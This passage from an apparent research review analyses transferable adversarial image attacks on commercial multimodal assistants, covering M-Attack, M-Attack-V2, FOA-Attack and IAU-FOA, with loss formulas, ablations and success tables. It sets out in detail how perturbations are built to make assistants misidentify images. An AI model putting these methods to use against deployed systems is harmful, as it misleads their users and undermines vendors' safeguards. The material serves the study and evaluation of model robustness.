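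| Answer | GPT-4o | Claude-3.5 | Llama-3.2 | Qwen2-VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes (attack counted as successful) | 27 | 45 | 43 | 47 |
| No | 73 | 54 | 42 | 52 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Refused | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With 100 images, each success rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so GPT-4o's lower figure is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other three are too close to rank. All four models are from 2024, and the results are weak evidence about later ones.

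A strength of the test is that the perturbations came from a single public image classifier, ViT, which was not trained to match pictures with text. The attack also did not query the assistants during the search. If a good part of the 27 to 47 successes is genuine, perturbations from variants of one ordinary classifier transfer to commercial systems.

But the question is leading, because it supplies the attacker's label and asks the assistant only to agree. A "yes" therefore doesn't show that the assistant would have named the object unprompted. The test on classifiers was stricter, since the target label had to score higher than 999 others. That may be why the success rates on the assistants look high beside the 22% average for examples from the same surrogate against convolutional networks. The average against the four held-out transformers was 51%, so the assistants' image encoders may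 also behave more like ViT. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Liang and colleagues report no baseline for unattacked images, which makes the absolute numbers hard to interpret. If GPT-4o also said yes to the wrong label on, say, 5 of the 100 original photographs, the attack would account for about 22 of its 27 yes answers. One example image in the paper shows a viaduct, with "bullet train" as its target label, and a viewer might reasonably suspect a train in the unaltered photograph.

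Three easy controls would have helped: the same question about the original image, the same question about the attacked image but with a different wrong label, and an open request to name the object. Liang and colleagues also tried only one attack on the assistants, so the result doesn't show how much the disturbed features or the second copy contributed compared with a plain attack on one ViT.

### The cost advantage has narrowed

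The usual argument for a self-ensemble is that it takes fewer resources. The attacker has to find and download only one model, and needs less memory if all variants share its weights. A conventional ensemble of twenty models requires twenty gradient computations in each step, so researchers have mostly used fewer than five models. Self-ensembles can also require extra computation. LGV and the More Bayesian Attack need a further training run, and two copies of a network take about twice as long per step as one.

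Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, eliminated much of the extra computation needed to attack separate models. A conventional ensemble attack uses the same models in every step. Their selective ensemble attack instead picks four models at random from a pool of twenty at each step. Each step still takes only four gradient computations, but ten steps use most of the pool. LGV similarly uses its saved copies one after another, so this saving is possible whether or not the members come from one network.

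At a budget of 16/255, a momentum attack on a fixed group of four models succeeded on 72.6% of images, averaged over eight targets. Drawing four models at a time from the pool of twenty raised this to 88.4%, and using all twenty in every step raised it to 93.2% but took five times the computation. The gain was smaller when Yang and colleagues combined the method with stronger attacks, and it averaged 8.5 points across eight underlying attacks. The gain was large against transformers, even though the pool contained only convolutional networks. For example, success on a standard vision transformer rose from 55% to 77%.

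A version that uses less compute is more relevant to self-ensembles. It drew two models per step without repeats, so ten steps used each of the twenty models once. That attack averaged 85.5%, 13 points more than the fixed group of four, and took 4.2 minutes and 10.2 gigabytes of graphics memory for all 1,000 images. An attacker who runs two copies of one network in each step could instead run two different networks with similar compute per step.

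Yang and colleagues compared their method mainly with other multi-model attacks, so there is no direct comparison with the More Bayesian Attack or Feature Tuning Mixup. They also assume that twenty suitable models are available. That is true for ImageNet classifiers, which anyone can download, but not for every specialised task. A self-ensemble still makes sense for an attacker who has only one good surrogate, or whose hardware can hold only one large model.

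They also tested the selective attack on two assistants, Qwen and ChatGLM. On 100 images, success rose from 40% to 52% on Qwen and from 39% to 50% on ChatGLM. Each gain is less than two standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. The attacks were untargeted, and success meant only that the assistant's one-word label differed from its label for the original image, so a switch from "dog" to "puppy" would count. The figures are not comparable with those for Feature Tuning Mixup, which required agreement with a chosen label.

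### How much depends on the surrogate

The choice of surrogate can matter more than the number of variants or models. Yang and colleagues also attacked two transformers using groups of four networks from a single family. Attacks built on four DenseNets succeeded on 57% of images and those built on four VGGs on 45%, while using one network from each of four families reached 60%. Choosing DenseNets over VGGs therefore raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, and mixing families raised it by only 3 more.

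In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) went furthest in relying on one surrogate. They used a single CLIP model to find a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any photograph to make other models misidentify it as a chosen object. In the ImageNet tests, the object was a hen. They optimised the pattern on public images from classes that do not overlap with ImageNet's.

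A single pattern has to work on pictures of very different things, so the loss looks at the change that the pattern causes. Let $\tau$ be the pattern, $t$ a random transformation such as a small rotation, and $v$ the vector that CLIP assigns to an image or a text. For an image $x$ of a monkey, the attack raises

$$\cos\big(v_{t(x+\tau)} - v_{x},\;\; v_{\text{hen}} - v_{\text{monkey}}\big)$$

relative to the same score for every other label. The pattern should thus move the image's vector in the direction that leads from the word "monkey" to the word "hen". Subtracting the original vectors removes features that the training images happen to share, such as a bluish tint, which the pattern would otherwise learn to compensate for.

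Xu and colleagues repeated the attack with two other public models that relate images to text, ImageBind and SigLIP. They used a perturbation budget of 32/255, twice the usual limit in transfer studies.

| Surrogate | Average over seven classifier families | Vision transformers (ViT) | VGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 69.7% | 63.4% | 65.8% |
| ImageBind | 65.0% | 39.4% | 76.3% |
| SigLIP | 51.5% | 14.7% | 62.5% |

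Each row used the same method, but the average varied by 18 points and the success against vision transformers by almost 49. ImageBind was a better surrogate than CLIP against the VGG networks, so CLIP was not the best for every target.

A surrogate that works well for one attack can also work badly for another. Xu and colleagues took three earlier targeted attacks and replaced their usual surrogate, ResNet-50, with the same CLIP model. Average success fell from 41% to 9% for the first attack, from 65% to 11% for the second, and from 67% to 28% for the third, which trains a separate network to generate perturbations. The third attack's success against vision transformers nevertheless rose from 28% to 61%. This CLIP model's image encoder is a vision transformer, so resemblance to the target seems to have helped here too.

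To test the assistants, Xu and colleagues lowered the budget to 16/255 and submitted 100 images with the hen pattern. Their prompt asked each assistant to say concisely what was in the picture and did not suggest an answer. Claude-3.5 named only a hen for 52 images, GPT-4 for 34 and GPT-4o for 16. The assistants named both a hen and the original object for another 28, 30 and 38 images respectively. Xu and colleagues count both kinds of answer as successes, which gives success rates of 80%, 64% and 54%. In 24 other cases, GPT-4o described the hen as an unnatural overlay, which they count as detection.

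Four earlier attacks reached between 1% and 11% on the same assistants, which makes it unlikely that the assistants often report hens by mistake. Because the question was open, the newer attack's result is stronger evidence of transfer than agreement with a suggested label would be. However, all 100 images carried the same pattern and targeted the same object, so the result is a good estimate for that pattern but not for the method with other targets.

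The attack uses a self-ensemble in the broad sense, since it runs its single CLIP model on randomly rotated, resized, shifted and partly covered versions of every image. When Xu and colleagues removed these transformations and kept everything else, its success rate fell from 78% to 2% against ImageNet-trained ResNets and from 63% to 6% against vision transformers.

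## Multi-resolution attacks on CLIP and the first tests on chat assistants

The hen pattern of Xu and colleagues transferred well only because the search used random views of each image. In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan had already published an attack on CLIP that used noisy and shifted views and, unusually, built the perturbation from pieces at many resolutions. Both ideas came from their multi-resolution defence.

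### One perturbation from 224 grids

An ordinary attack on CLIP adjusts the pixels of a single full-size perturbation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan adjust 224 perturbations at once. The smallest is a single pixel, the next is a grid of 2 by 2, and the last has the full 224 by 224. They enlarge every grid to full size with smooth interpolation and add the results. If $P_r$ is the grid with $r$ pixels a side and $U_r$ is the enlargement, the perturbation is

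$$P = \sum_{r=1}^{224} U_r(P_r).$$

The attacker then chooses a target text $T$ and changes all the grids together to raise the average CLIP score

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\cos(v_{t(X+P)},\, v_{T})\big],$$

where $X$ is the original image and $t$ adds random pixel noise and a small random shift. The search takes 300 gradient steps. The target can also be a picture, whose CLIP vector then replaces the text's vector.

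The grids hold about 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as the perturbation they add up to. The full-size grid could produce any of the same perturbations by itself, so the other grids only change which one the search finds.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked a painting of Isaac Newton with the targets "Albert Einstein", "Queen Elizabeth" and "Nikola Tesla", and the search mostly redrew the face. They report that people, GPT-4o and Gemini Advanced could all recognise the new person. They also generated pictures of ImageNet classes by attacking seven ordinary classifiers together, and GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced gave the right answer in all eight cases. These results show that the method can generate recognisable images, but the images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because people see the new content too.

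### Why broad shapes appear

Researchers studying what neural networks respond to had encountered the noise problem years earlier. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how plain optimisation of pixels fills an image with fine, meaningless patterns. These seem to arise partly because many networks shrink their internal image from layer to layer, which leaves a chessboard pattern in the gradient. Randomly shifting the image suppresses such patterns, because those that depend on exact pixel positions stop working when the image moves.

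The grids work differently, as a small invented example shows. The image is 4 by 4 pixels, and the perturbation is the sum of three grids, 1, 2 and 4 pixels a side, each enlarged to full size by copying its values. Brightening any pixel by one unit raises the score by 1. Each number in the finest grid controls one pixel, so its gradient is 1. Each number in the 2 by 2 grid controls four pixels, so its gradient is 4, and the single number in the coarsest grid controls all sixteen, so its gradient is 16. If all grids use the same learning rate, one gradient step moves every pixel 21 times as far as the finest grid alone would.

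If the score instead rises when the pixels follow a chessboard of lighter and darker squares, the gains and losses cancel in both coarse grids, so only the finest grid changes and there is no speed-up. The search therefore builds broad patterns long before fine ones, though it can still produce both. Rewriting the image in this way is known in optimisation as preconditioning. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that it leaves the objective unchanged but affects how likely the search is to end at one solution rather than another.

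The same reasoning gives a rough formula for the full attack. A pattern that repeats $f$ times across the image needs a grid of at least $2f$ pixels a side, so its speed-up is about

$$\sum_{r=2f}^{224} \Big(\frac{224}{r}\Big)^2 \approx 224^2\Big(\frac{1}{2f} - \frac{1}{224}\Big).$$

That is about 2,300 for a pattern with 10 repeats, 1,000 for one with 20, and under 30 for one with 100. The speed-up is roughly proportional to $1/f$, except for the finest patterns.

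This affects how to read the paper's image spectra. A spectrum shows how much of an image's contrast comes from coarse patterns and how much from fine ones. In natural photographs, power falls with frequency roughly as $1/f^2$, while in white noise it is the same at every frequency. Fort and Lakshminarayanan write that their generated images have a spectrum similar to that of natural images. The caption calls the same spectrum white-noise-like, probably by mistake, since the caption then contrasts these images with standard noise-like attacks. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used nearly the same procedure to generate whole pictures and also found that power falls as about $1/f^2$.

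However, the grids could produce much of that spectrum by themselves. Power is the square of strength, so a speed-up of $1/f$ turns a white-noise gradient into a perturbation whose power falls as about $1/f^2$. Random gradients would also explain the original paper's observation that the values in grid $r$ shrink roughly as $1/r$. Each number in that grid sums the gradients of $(224/r)^2$ pixels, and a sum of that many independent random numbers has a typical size proportional to $224/r$. This calculation covers a single step and simplifies the interpolation, so the real spectrum may have other causes too. But a natural-looking spectrum is poor evidence that the search has found natural content, because people recognise Einstein by where the light and dark areas lie, which a power spectrum doesn't record.

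### What needs one model and what needs several

Noise and shifts make a self-ensemble in the wide sense. The grids also need only one model, so they belong in the same category, though strictly they vary the scale of the perturbation rather than the model. Adding more CLIP models makes a multi-model ensemble. Fort and Lakshminarayanan write that they designed their attacks to work on a set of models, and they used OpenCLIP, a family of openly available copies of CLIP. They don't say how many models they used to make the images they showed to assistants.

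*Direct Ascent Synthesis* combines self-ensembling with an ensemble of models. Each step uses 32 noisy, shifted views of the image and three CLIP models, which would give 96 gradients if every view goes through every model. The three models are all small vision transformers with the same architecture but different training, so they are less varied than three models could be. Fort and Whitaker found that one model was enough to generate good pictures and that using three improved them only marginally. They also found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at the task, for no obvious reason.

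Neither paper measures what each ingredient does for transfer, and both compare only how the pictures look. Fort and Lakshminarayanan show four pictures made to match a text about the University of Cambridge. The plain full-size perturbation looks like noise. Adding noise to the search gives a hint of structure, adding random shifts brings out the shapes of buildings, and adding the full set of grids gives a clear picture. Because they add the ingredients in a fixed order, the comparison doesn't show what the grids would do without the shifts. Fort and Whitaker start with plain pixels, add noise, shifts and several models in one step, and then add the grids.

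A comment under Fort's blog post *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* gives another reason not to credit everything to the grids. The commenter points out that VQGAN+CLIP, a popular image generator from 2021, also optimised a CLIP score over randomly altered views, though it adjusted the internal code of a separate image model instead of pixels. One common alteration blacked out everything except a random rectangle, and the commenter suggests that this also pushed the search towards large shapes.

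### A turtle and a portrait

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried the attack on four commercial assistants. They changed a photograph of a sea turtle towards the text "a cannon", and a photograph of Stephen Hawking towards a still from Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" music video. They made five versions of each, with budgets from 20/255 to 100/255, and sent every version with the question "What do you see in this photo?" The 30/255 turtle took about a minute to make on one graphics processor.

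| Assistant | 20/255 | 30/255 | 40/255 | 70/255 | 100/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Turtle | Cannon | Cannon | Cannon | Cannon |
| Bing Copilot | Turtle | Cannon | Cannon | Cannon | Cannon |
| Claude 3 | Turtle | Cannon | Cannon | Cannon | Cannon |
| Gemini Advanced | Turtle | Turtle | Turtle | Cannon and turtle | Cannon |

The full answers mixed old and new content. At 30/255, Claude 3 described an old cannon submerged underwater, keeping the turtle's surroundings. At 70/255, Gemini described a turtle in a red jacket firing a cannon. At 100/255, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini all described the picture as artistic or stylised, which suggests the image no longer looked like an ordinary photograph. The attack also worked on Google Lens, a visual search tool.

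The paper identifies the Claude model it tested as Claude 3 Opus in the text and the rows of results, but as Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model, in the captions.

The portrait gave a less tidy result.

| Budget | GPT-4 | Bing Copilot | Claude 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Stephen Hawking | Person in a wheelchair | Elderly man in a wheelchair |
| 20/255 | Stephen Hawking | Person on a bench | Smiling man in a wheelchair |
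| 30/255 | "Never Gonna Give You Up" | Seated person singing into a microphone | Young blond man singing |
| 40/255 | "Never Gonna Give You Up" | Seated person with a musical instrument | Young blond man, 1980s pop music |
| 70/255 | "Never Gonna Give You Up" | Two people indoors | 1980s music video |
| 100/255 | A singer, possibly Rick Astley | Person singing into a microphone | 1980s music video |

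Gemini refused to answer for any version of the image, including the original, probably because the photograph shows a face. Only GPT-4 named the video. The other two may count as successes, depending on how success is defined: "young blond man singing" is a fair description of the target, but "two people indoors" hardly is. Bing's answers also moved away from the target at 70/255 and back towards it at 100/255. The paper gives one answer per image and assistant, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between replies.

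### How far two pictures go

These results do show that a perturbation built on openly available CLIP models can change what a commercial assistant describes. The question was open-ended, unlike the yes-or-no question in Liang and colleagues' test. The answers on the original photographs serve as a control, and none of them mentioned a cannon or a singer.

These tests give little evidence of how often the attack works. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used two pairs of images and don't explain how they chose them. An attack that fails on half of all images would still succeed on both of two random images a quarter of the time. Counting assistants as separate trials doesn't help much, because they all saw the same pictures. Microsoft also built Bing Copilot on OpenAI's models, so its answers may not be independent of GPT-4's. At 30/255, both assistants described a cannon mounted on a stone base.

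The budgets are also large, and even the smallest is above the 16/255 that is usual in transfer studies. At 20/255, none of the assistants' seven answers described the target. The turtle and the portrait therefore provide no evidence that the attack works at the usual limits. This may be partly because the limit applies to the sum of the grids. If coarse grids have already brightened an area by 15/255, a budget of 20/255 leaves only 5/255 for finer grids to brighten it further.

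Fort and Lakshminarayanan conclude that building the perturbation at many resolutions helps it transfer, but they don't report testing the assistants on a single-resolution perturbation made with the same models at the same budget. That perturbation might have failed completely, or it might also have made the assistants mistake the turtle for a cannon at 30/255.

They call the images early versions of a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to break its safety rules. They also present them as a counterexample to a study that found image jailbreaks hard to transfer, but making an assistant misname a turtle is a different and easier task than jailbreaking it. Fort and Whitaker later wrote that these were the first transferable attacks on proprietary models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, but other researchers had already attacked Google's assistant Bard in 2023.

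All four assistants are also old now, and later researchers have tested newer ones with other attacks. For example, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports raising the attack success rate from 8% to 30% on Claude 4.0 and from 98% to 100% on GPT-5.

### Would people see the cannon too?

Fort and Lakshminarayanan didn't report showing the turtle to people, and their method favours changes that people notice. A chessboard of pixels 30 units too light or too dark blurs into even grey at a distance, while a barrel-shaped patch 30 units too light stays visible, although the maximum change is the same. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) raised this as a general problem with using the maximum norm to judge what people perceive.

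Fort and Lakshminarayanan want attacks to be visible, in line with their interpretability-robustness hypothesis. That is a reasonable aim for the defence, but it weakens the case for calling the images attacks. If people also see a cannon at a budget of 70/255, Gemini's answer is partly correct.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* suggests why visibility and transfer might be linked. CLIP reduces an image's 150,528 pixel values to 512 numbers, and many images therefore share almost the same vector. Some look like the target and others look like noise. A noise pattern may score well only because of one model's particular weights, but an image that looks like a cannon should also score well on other models that have learned what cannons look like. A search that favours recognisable images should therefore produce images that transfer better. The apples that Fort and Lakshminarayanan generated from their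 defended network fit this account, since other classifiers recognised them too.

*Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks* (2019) found that coarse, low-frequency targeted examples transferred better than high-frequency ones, and speculated that they lie closer to natural images and depend less on each model's decision boundaries. But *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* found that low-frequency perturbations had a significant advantage only against defended models. Coarse structure may therefore help less against an assistant with an undefended image encoder than the turtle suggests.

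Fort and Whitaker don't settle whether visible resemblance explains the transfer, because they tested image generation, not transfer. They also say they lack a complete theory of why using many resolutions prevents noise-like solutions. It would be fairly easy to test the resemblance explanation by showing people and assistants the same images at rising perturbation budgets. If both start to identify a cannon at about the same budget, resemblance is probably enough. If assistants switch at 30/255 while people see only a turtle until 70/255, the perturbation must also exploit something the models share with one another but not with people.

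## Attacks on proprietary models that use many views of an image

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's two examples, a turtle and a portrait, don't show whether an attack built on random views works on more pictures and at the usual budget. From 2025 onwards, other researchers tested such attacks on commercial assistants, with 100 or 1,000 image pairs and a budget of 16/255. Their attacks don't use multi-resolution grids, and the target is a second photograph instead of a sentence. For example, the attacker changes a picture of a dog until CLIP models give any part of it nearly the same vector as a picture of a train.

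### M-Attack: random crops and three CLIP models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined images that had failed to fool commercial assistants in three earlier attacks. They found that the pixel changes looked almost like uniform noise, with no clear shapes. The assistants often detected that something was wrong with the image without identifying the target. In 76% of one attack's failures on Gemini 2.0, for example, the reply was vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Li and colleagues concluded that a perturbation has to contain recognisable details of the target.

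Their method, M-Attack, repeats three steps 300 times:

1. Cut a random crop covering 50% to 100% of the attacked image and enlarge it to full size. Do the same with the target image.
2. Compute the cosine score between the two crops under each of three CLIP models, and average the three scores.
3. Move every pixel value in the crop by 1/255 in the direction that raises the average, and pull back any value that leaves the budget.

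With $c$ and $c'$ for the random crops and $v_j$ for the vector from the $j$-th CLIP model, the attack looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{c,\,c'}\Big[\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \cos\big(v_j(c(x+\delta)),\; v_j(c'(x_{\text{target}}))\big)\Big].$$

The crops form a self-ensemble, and the three CLIP models form a small multi-model ensemble. Each step uses only one pair of crops, so the variety comes from using different pairs over the run. The crops also concentrate the changes near the middle of the image, because a square crop with half the image's area always contains the central 17%, while most such crops leave out any given corner.

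Li and colleagues took 100 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and scored the results in two ways. For the attack success rate, the same assistant described the attacked image and the target image, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted any score above 0.3 as a success, which is lenient because descriptions that share only a theme can pass. For the second measure, people gave each target several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and GPT-4o checked how many appeared in the assistant's description of the attacked image.

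| Assistant | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | Over half the keywords | All keywords |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |

The paper's claim of over 90% success refers to the similarity score on the three OpenAI models. On 1,000 images, the rate for GPT-4o was 87%.

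The evaluation included no unattacked images, but AttackVLM, one of the weaker rival attacks, serves as a rough control. It matches whole images on a single CLIP model, and it passed the similarity threshold on 0–2% of images and matched at least one keyword on 4–9%. Coincidence therefore explains very little of M-Attack's success on GPT-4o and only a small part of its success on Claude.

Lowering the perturbation budget reduced attack success most on the models that were hardest to attack. At 8/255, the success rate was still 82% on GPT-4o but fell to 46% on Gemini 2.0 and 5% on Claude 3.5.

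### What the crops and the encoders each contributed

Cropping the attacked image was essential, but cropping the target image made little difference. When Li and colleagues matched whole images to each other, they got the highest similarity on the CLIP models and the lowest success on the assistants. This is the overfitting that Dong and colleagues described for classifiers. Random rotations and shifts worked fairly well in place of crops, but random colour changes did not.

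Crops can also be too small. When they covered only 10% to 40% of the image, success fell from 95% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 26% to zero on Claude 3.5. Such a crop may miss the main object, and the search then matches one piece of background to another.

The encoders mattered too. Li and colleagues report that using one CLIP model instead of three reduced success by about 40%, and that crops and encoders together gained more than the sum of their separate gains. It therefore makes little sense to credit either with a fixed share of the result. Removing one encoder at a time gave a more detailed picture:

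| CLIP models in the attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without the model that uses 32-pixel patches | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without the model that uses 16-pixel patches | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without the model that uses 14-pixel patches | 66% | 39% | 17% |

All four versions used the same cropping, so the differences come from the encoders. The attack on Claude depended almost entirely on the CLIP model with the coarsest patches, while the attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini hardly needed it. Extra crops on the other two encoders probably would not have made up for leaving it out, however many were used. The three CLIP models also differ in size and training data, so patch size may not be the only reason.

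### M-Attack-V2: averaging the crops

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (February 2026) presents M-Attack-V2, a successor to M-Attack by a team that includes four of the original five developers. The results here come from a later revision of the paper, which includes assistants that were current in September 2026.

They found that M-Attack's search was surprisingly erratic. The cosine similarity between the gradients from two successive crops was almost zero, although the crops usually share most of their pixels. Even with the target held fixed, the similarity fell below 0.1 once the overlap was less than 80% of the area that the two crops covered together.

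The developers attribute the inconsistent gradients to the design of vision transformers, which cut an image along a fixed grid. If the patches are 16 pixels wide and the image moves by 8 pixels, half the content of every patch is new, and the gradient changes with it. The gradients of a ResNet-50, which has no such grid, stayed consistent when crops overlapped heavily. Cropping the target made the gradients less consistent, because it changed the goal of the search at every step.

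M-Attack-V2 makes four changes:

- Each step averages the gradients from ten crops of the attacked image instead of using one.
- The target image changes only slightly between steps. To keep some variety, the search also aims at two similar photographs from a public collection, with a combined weight of 0.3 against 1 for the target itself.
- A running average of past gradients guides each update, with a correction that stops a few pixels with huge gradients from dominating.
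- The ensemble has four CLIP models instead of three, and two of them use 32-pixel patches.

The argument for averaging uses a bound on the gradient's variance, which has the same form as the earlier formula for averaging correlated variants. The measurements suggest that the correlation is low for crops. M-Attack-V2 raised the similarity between successive gradients from near zero to about 0.2. If the original similarity was 0.025, averaging ten unrelated crops would be enough to raise it to 0.2, although the steadier target probably contributed.

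So crops of one image can vary far more than suggested by the invented figure of 0.8 for variants of one network. But that figure described errors relative to the target model, while the bound describes variation around the CLIP models' own average gradient. More crops therefore can't remove whatever is specific to CLIP.

The developers chose the encoders partly by testing on assistants. On Claude 3.7, they compared pairs of encoders that shared a patch size. Attacks using the two CLIP models with 32-pixel patches succeeded on 70% of images, while attacks using three other pairs succeeded on between 5% and 16%. The final set of four encoders reached 67%, so the two extra encoders did not help on Claude, but they helped greatly on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5.

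### Tests on assistants from September 2026

The tests again count a similarity above 0.3 as a success, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge.

| Assistant | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested | not tested |
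| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

On the larger sample, M-Attack-V2 gained between 10 and 29 points, far more than chance could explain. It kept much of its strength at half the budget (8/255), succeeding on 44% to 51% of 100 pairs on the three GPT-6 models and on 98% on Grok 4.7. At 4/255, its success rate on the GPT-6 models was at most 20%.

In 2025, OpenAI's models were easier to fool than Claude, but this has since reversed. The original M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images with GPT-4o and 29% with Claude 3.5, whereas the later figures were 40% for GPT-6 Astra and 85% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A change of judge can't easily account for this, because the share of images with at least one matching keyword also fell from 82% to 51% for the OpenAI models and rose from 31% to 91% for Claude. Newer assistants are therefore not uniformly harder to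 fool. The vendors don't publish their image encoders, so outsiders can only guess at the cause.

Reasoning about the image offered little protection in an earlier test. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image, sometimes flagged the central area as suspicious and inspected it, but still gave an answer close to the target. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images against o3.

The small samples make it hard to tell how much each part of the method contributes. With apparently identical settings, the paper reports success rates of 76%, 72% and 58% for M-Attack-V2 in three tests on 100 pairs with GPT-6 Luna. The ablation uses the 58% result as its baseline. Going back to one crop per step lowered success by 14 points on Luna and 11 on GPT-6 Astra, which is within the variation between those tests. Removing both the crop averaging and the extra target photographs lowered it by 26 and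 19 points, which is better evidence that the two together help. Removing momentum lowered success by 12 points on Luna but raised it by 2 on Astra.

The improved attack, M-Attack-V2, also uses more computation, because ten crops per step require ten times as many gradients per encoder. Its reported time is 24 seconds per image, against 22 for M-Attack, but this was measured with only two crops. M-Attack-V2 also does better with 100 steps than M-Attack does with 500, although at ten crops per step it uses 1,000 crops to M-Attack's 500.

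In a study where participants knew that some images had been altered, they still missed most of the altered ones. They detected 42% of the attacked images at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, and correctly identified at least 93% of the clean images. But they only had to say whether an image looked altered, so the study doesn't show whether any of them saw hints of the target. The developers found that successful perturbations had clearer target-like shapes than failed ones, which fits the idea that visible resemblance helps transfer.

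### FOA-Attack and IAU-FOA: matching patches as well as whole images

M-Attack reduces each crop to a single vector, but many assistants, such as LLaVA, give the language model a vector for each patch. FOA-Attack (2025) therefore aligns the attacked image with the target using both kinds of vector. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents an extension of FOA-Attack called IAU-FOA.

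An image can have many near-duplicate patches, such as dozens of patches of the same sky, so IAU-FOA first groups each image's patch vectors into ten clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. It then pairs the clusters by optimal transport, which moves weight from one set of points to another while minimising the total of weight moved times distance. Each cluster starts with a tenth of the weight, and the distance between two clusters is 1 minus their cosine similarity. The resulting plan sends most of each cluster's weight to the target cluster it most resembles, as far as the weights allow.

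In FOA-Attack, the transport is balanced, so every cluster must send and receive its full share. If the source has a patch of sky and the target shows a kitchen, the sky still has to match something, and the attack uses part of its budget on a meaningless resemblance. IAU-FOA relaxes this rule for clusters without a good match. The penalty for sending the wrong amount is normally 0.2. A cluster whose best similarity is 0.2, when the average best similarity is 0.5, gets a penalty of $0.2 \times 0.2/0.5 = 0.08$, so it can send much less.

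For encoder $m$, let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between cluster $i$ of the attacked image and cluster $j$ of the target, and $P_{ij}$ the share of the weight that moves between them. The loss is

$$J_m = \big[1 - \cos(v_m(x+\delta),\, v_m(x_{\text{target}}))\big] + 2\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(1 - S_{ij}).$$

The first term aligns the images as wholes and the second aligns their patches.

IAU-FOA also varies brightness and colour. At each step, it makes five copies of the attacked image, multiplies their brightness by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 respectively, and multiplies the red, green and blue values of each copy by separate random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. It then averages the gradients from all five copies, so the perturbation has to work under different exposures and colour balances.

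The five surrogate encoders are three CLIP models, DINOv2, which learned from images without text, and InternVL3-1B, a small open assistant. With five copies and five encoders, each step combines 25 gradients. The encoders' weights adapt during the search. If $A_m$ is encoder $m$'s current similarity score and $A_m'$ its previous one, its weight is

$$\omega_m = 5\,\frac{e^{A_m/A_m'}}{\sum_{n=1}^{5} e^{A_n/A_n'}} .$$

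An encoder whose score is rising faster than the others' gets more weight, but the effect is usually small. If one score rises by 10% and the others stay the same, that encoder's weight increases from 1 to 1.08, and even doubling the score only raises the weight to about 2. Successive scores often come from copies with different brightness, so a change in weight may reflect the copy more than the attack's progress.

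Jia and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a small step guided by balanced transport improves the match on a hidden model more than a step that pairs all clusters equally. One condition is that the hidden model's gradients agree with the right pairings. They acknowledge that nobody has shown this for any particular proprietary model.

### Results on 1,000 image pairs

Jia and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs from the same 2017 competition with 1,000 targets from MSCOCO. They ran the attack for 300 steps at 16/255 and asked each assistant to describe the image in at most 25 words. GPT-4o judged the descriptions, as in M-Attack's tests, but they counted an attack as successful only if the similarity was at least 0.5.

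They gave rival attacks the same five encoders, budget and number of steps, with one exception that doesn't affect the comparisons here, so differences between attacks can't come from the choice of surrogates. Averaged over six commercial assistants, M-Attack succeeded on 34.8% of pairs, FOA-Attack on 39.7%, M-Attack-V2 on 53.7% and IAU-FOA on 75.0%. Changes to the views and the matching therefore more than doubled the success rate. The attacks did not all use the same amount of computation, since some process several copies in each step and others only one.

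In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five newer assistants. MPCAttack, which matches features from several types of encoder, was the strongest competing attack on average.

| Assistant | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
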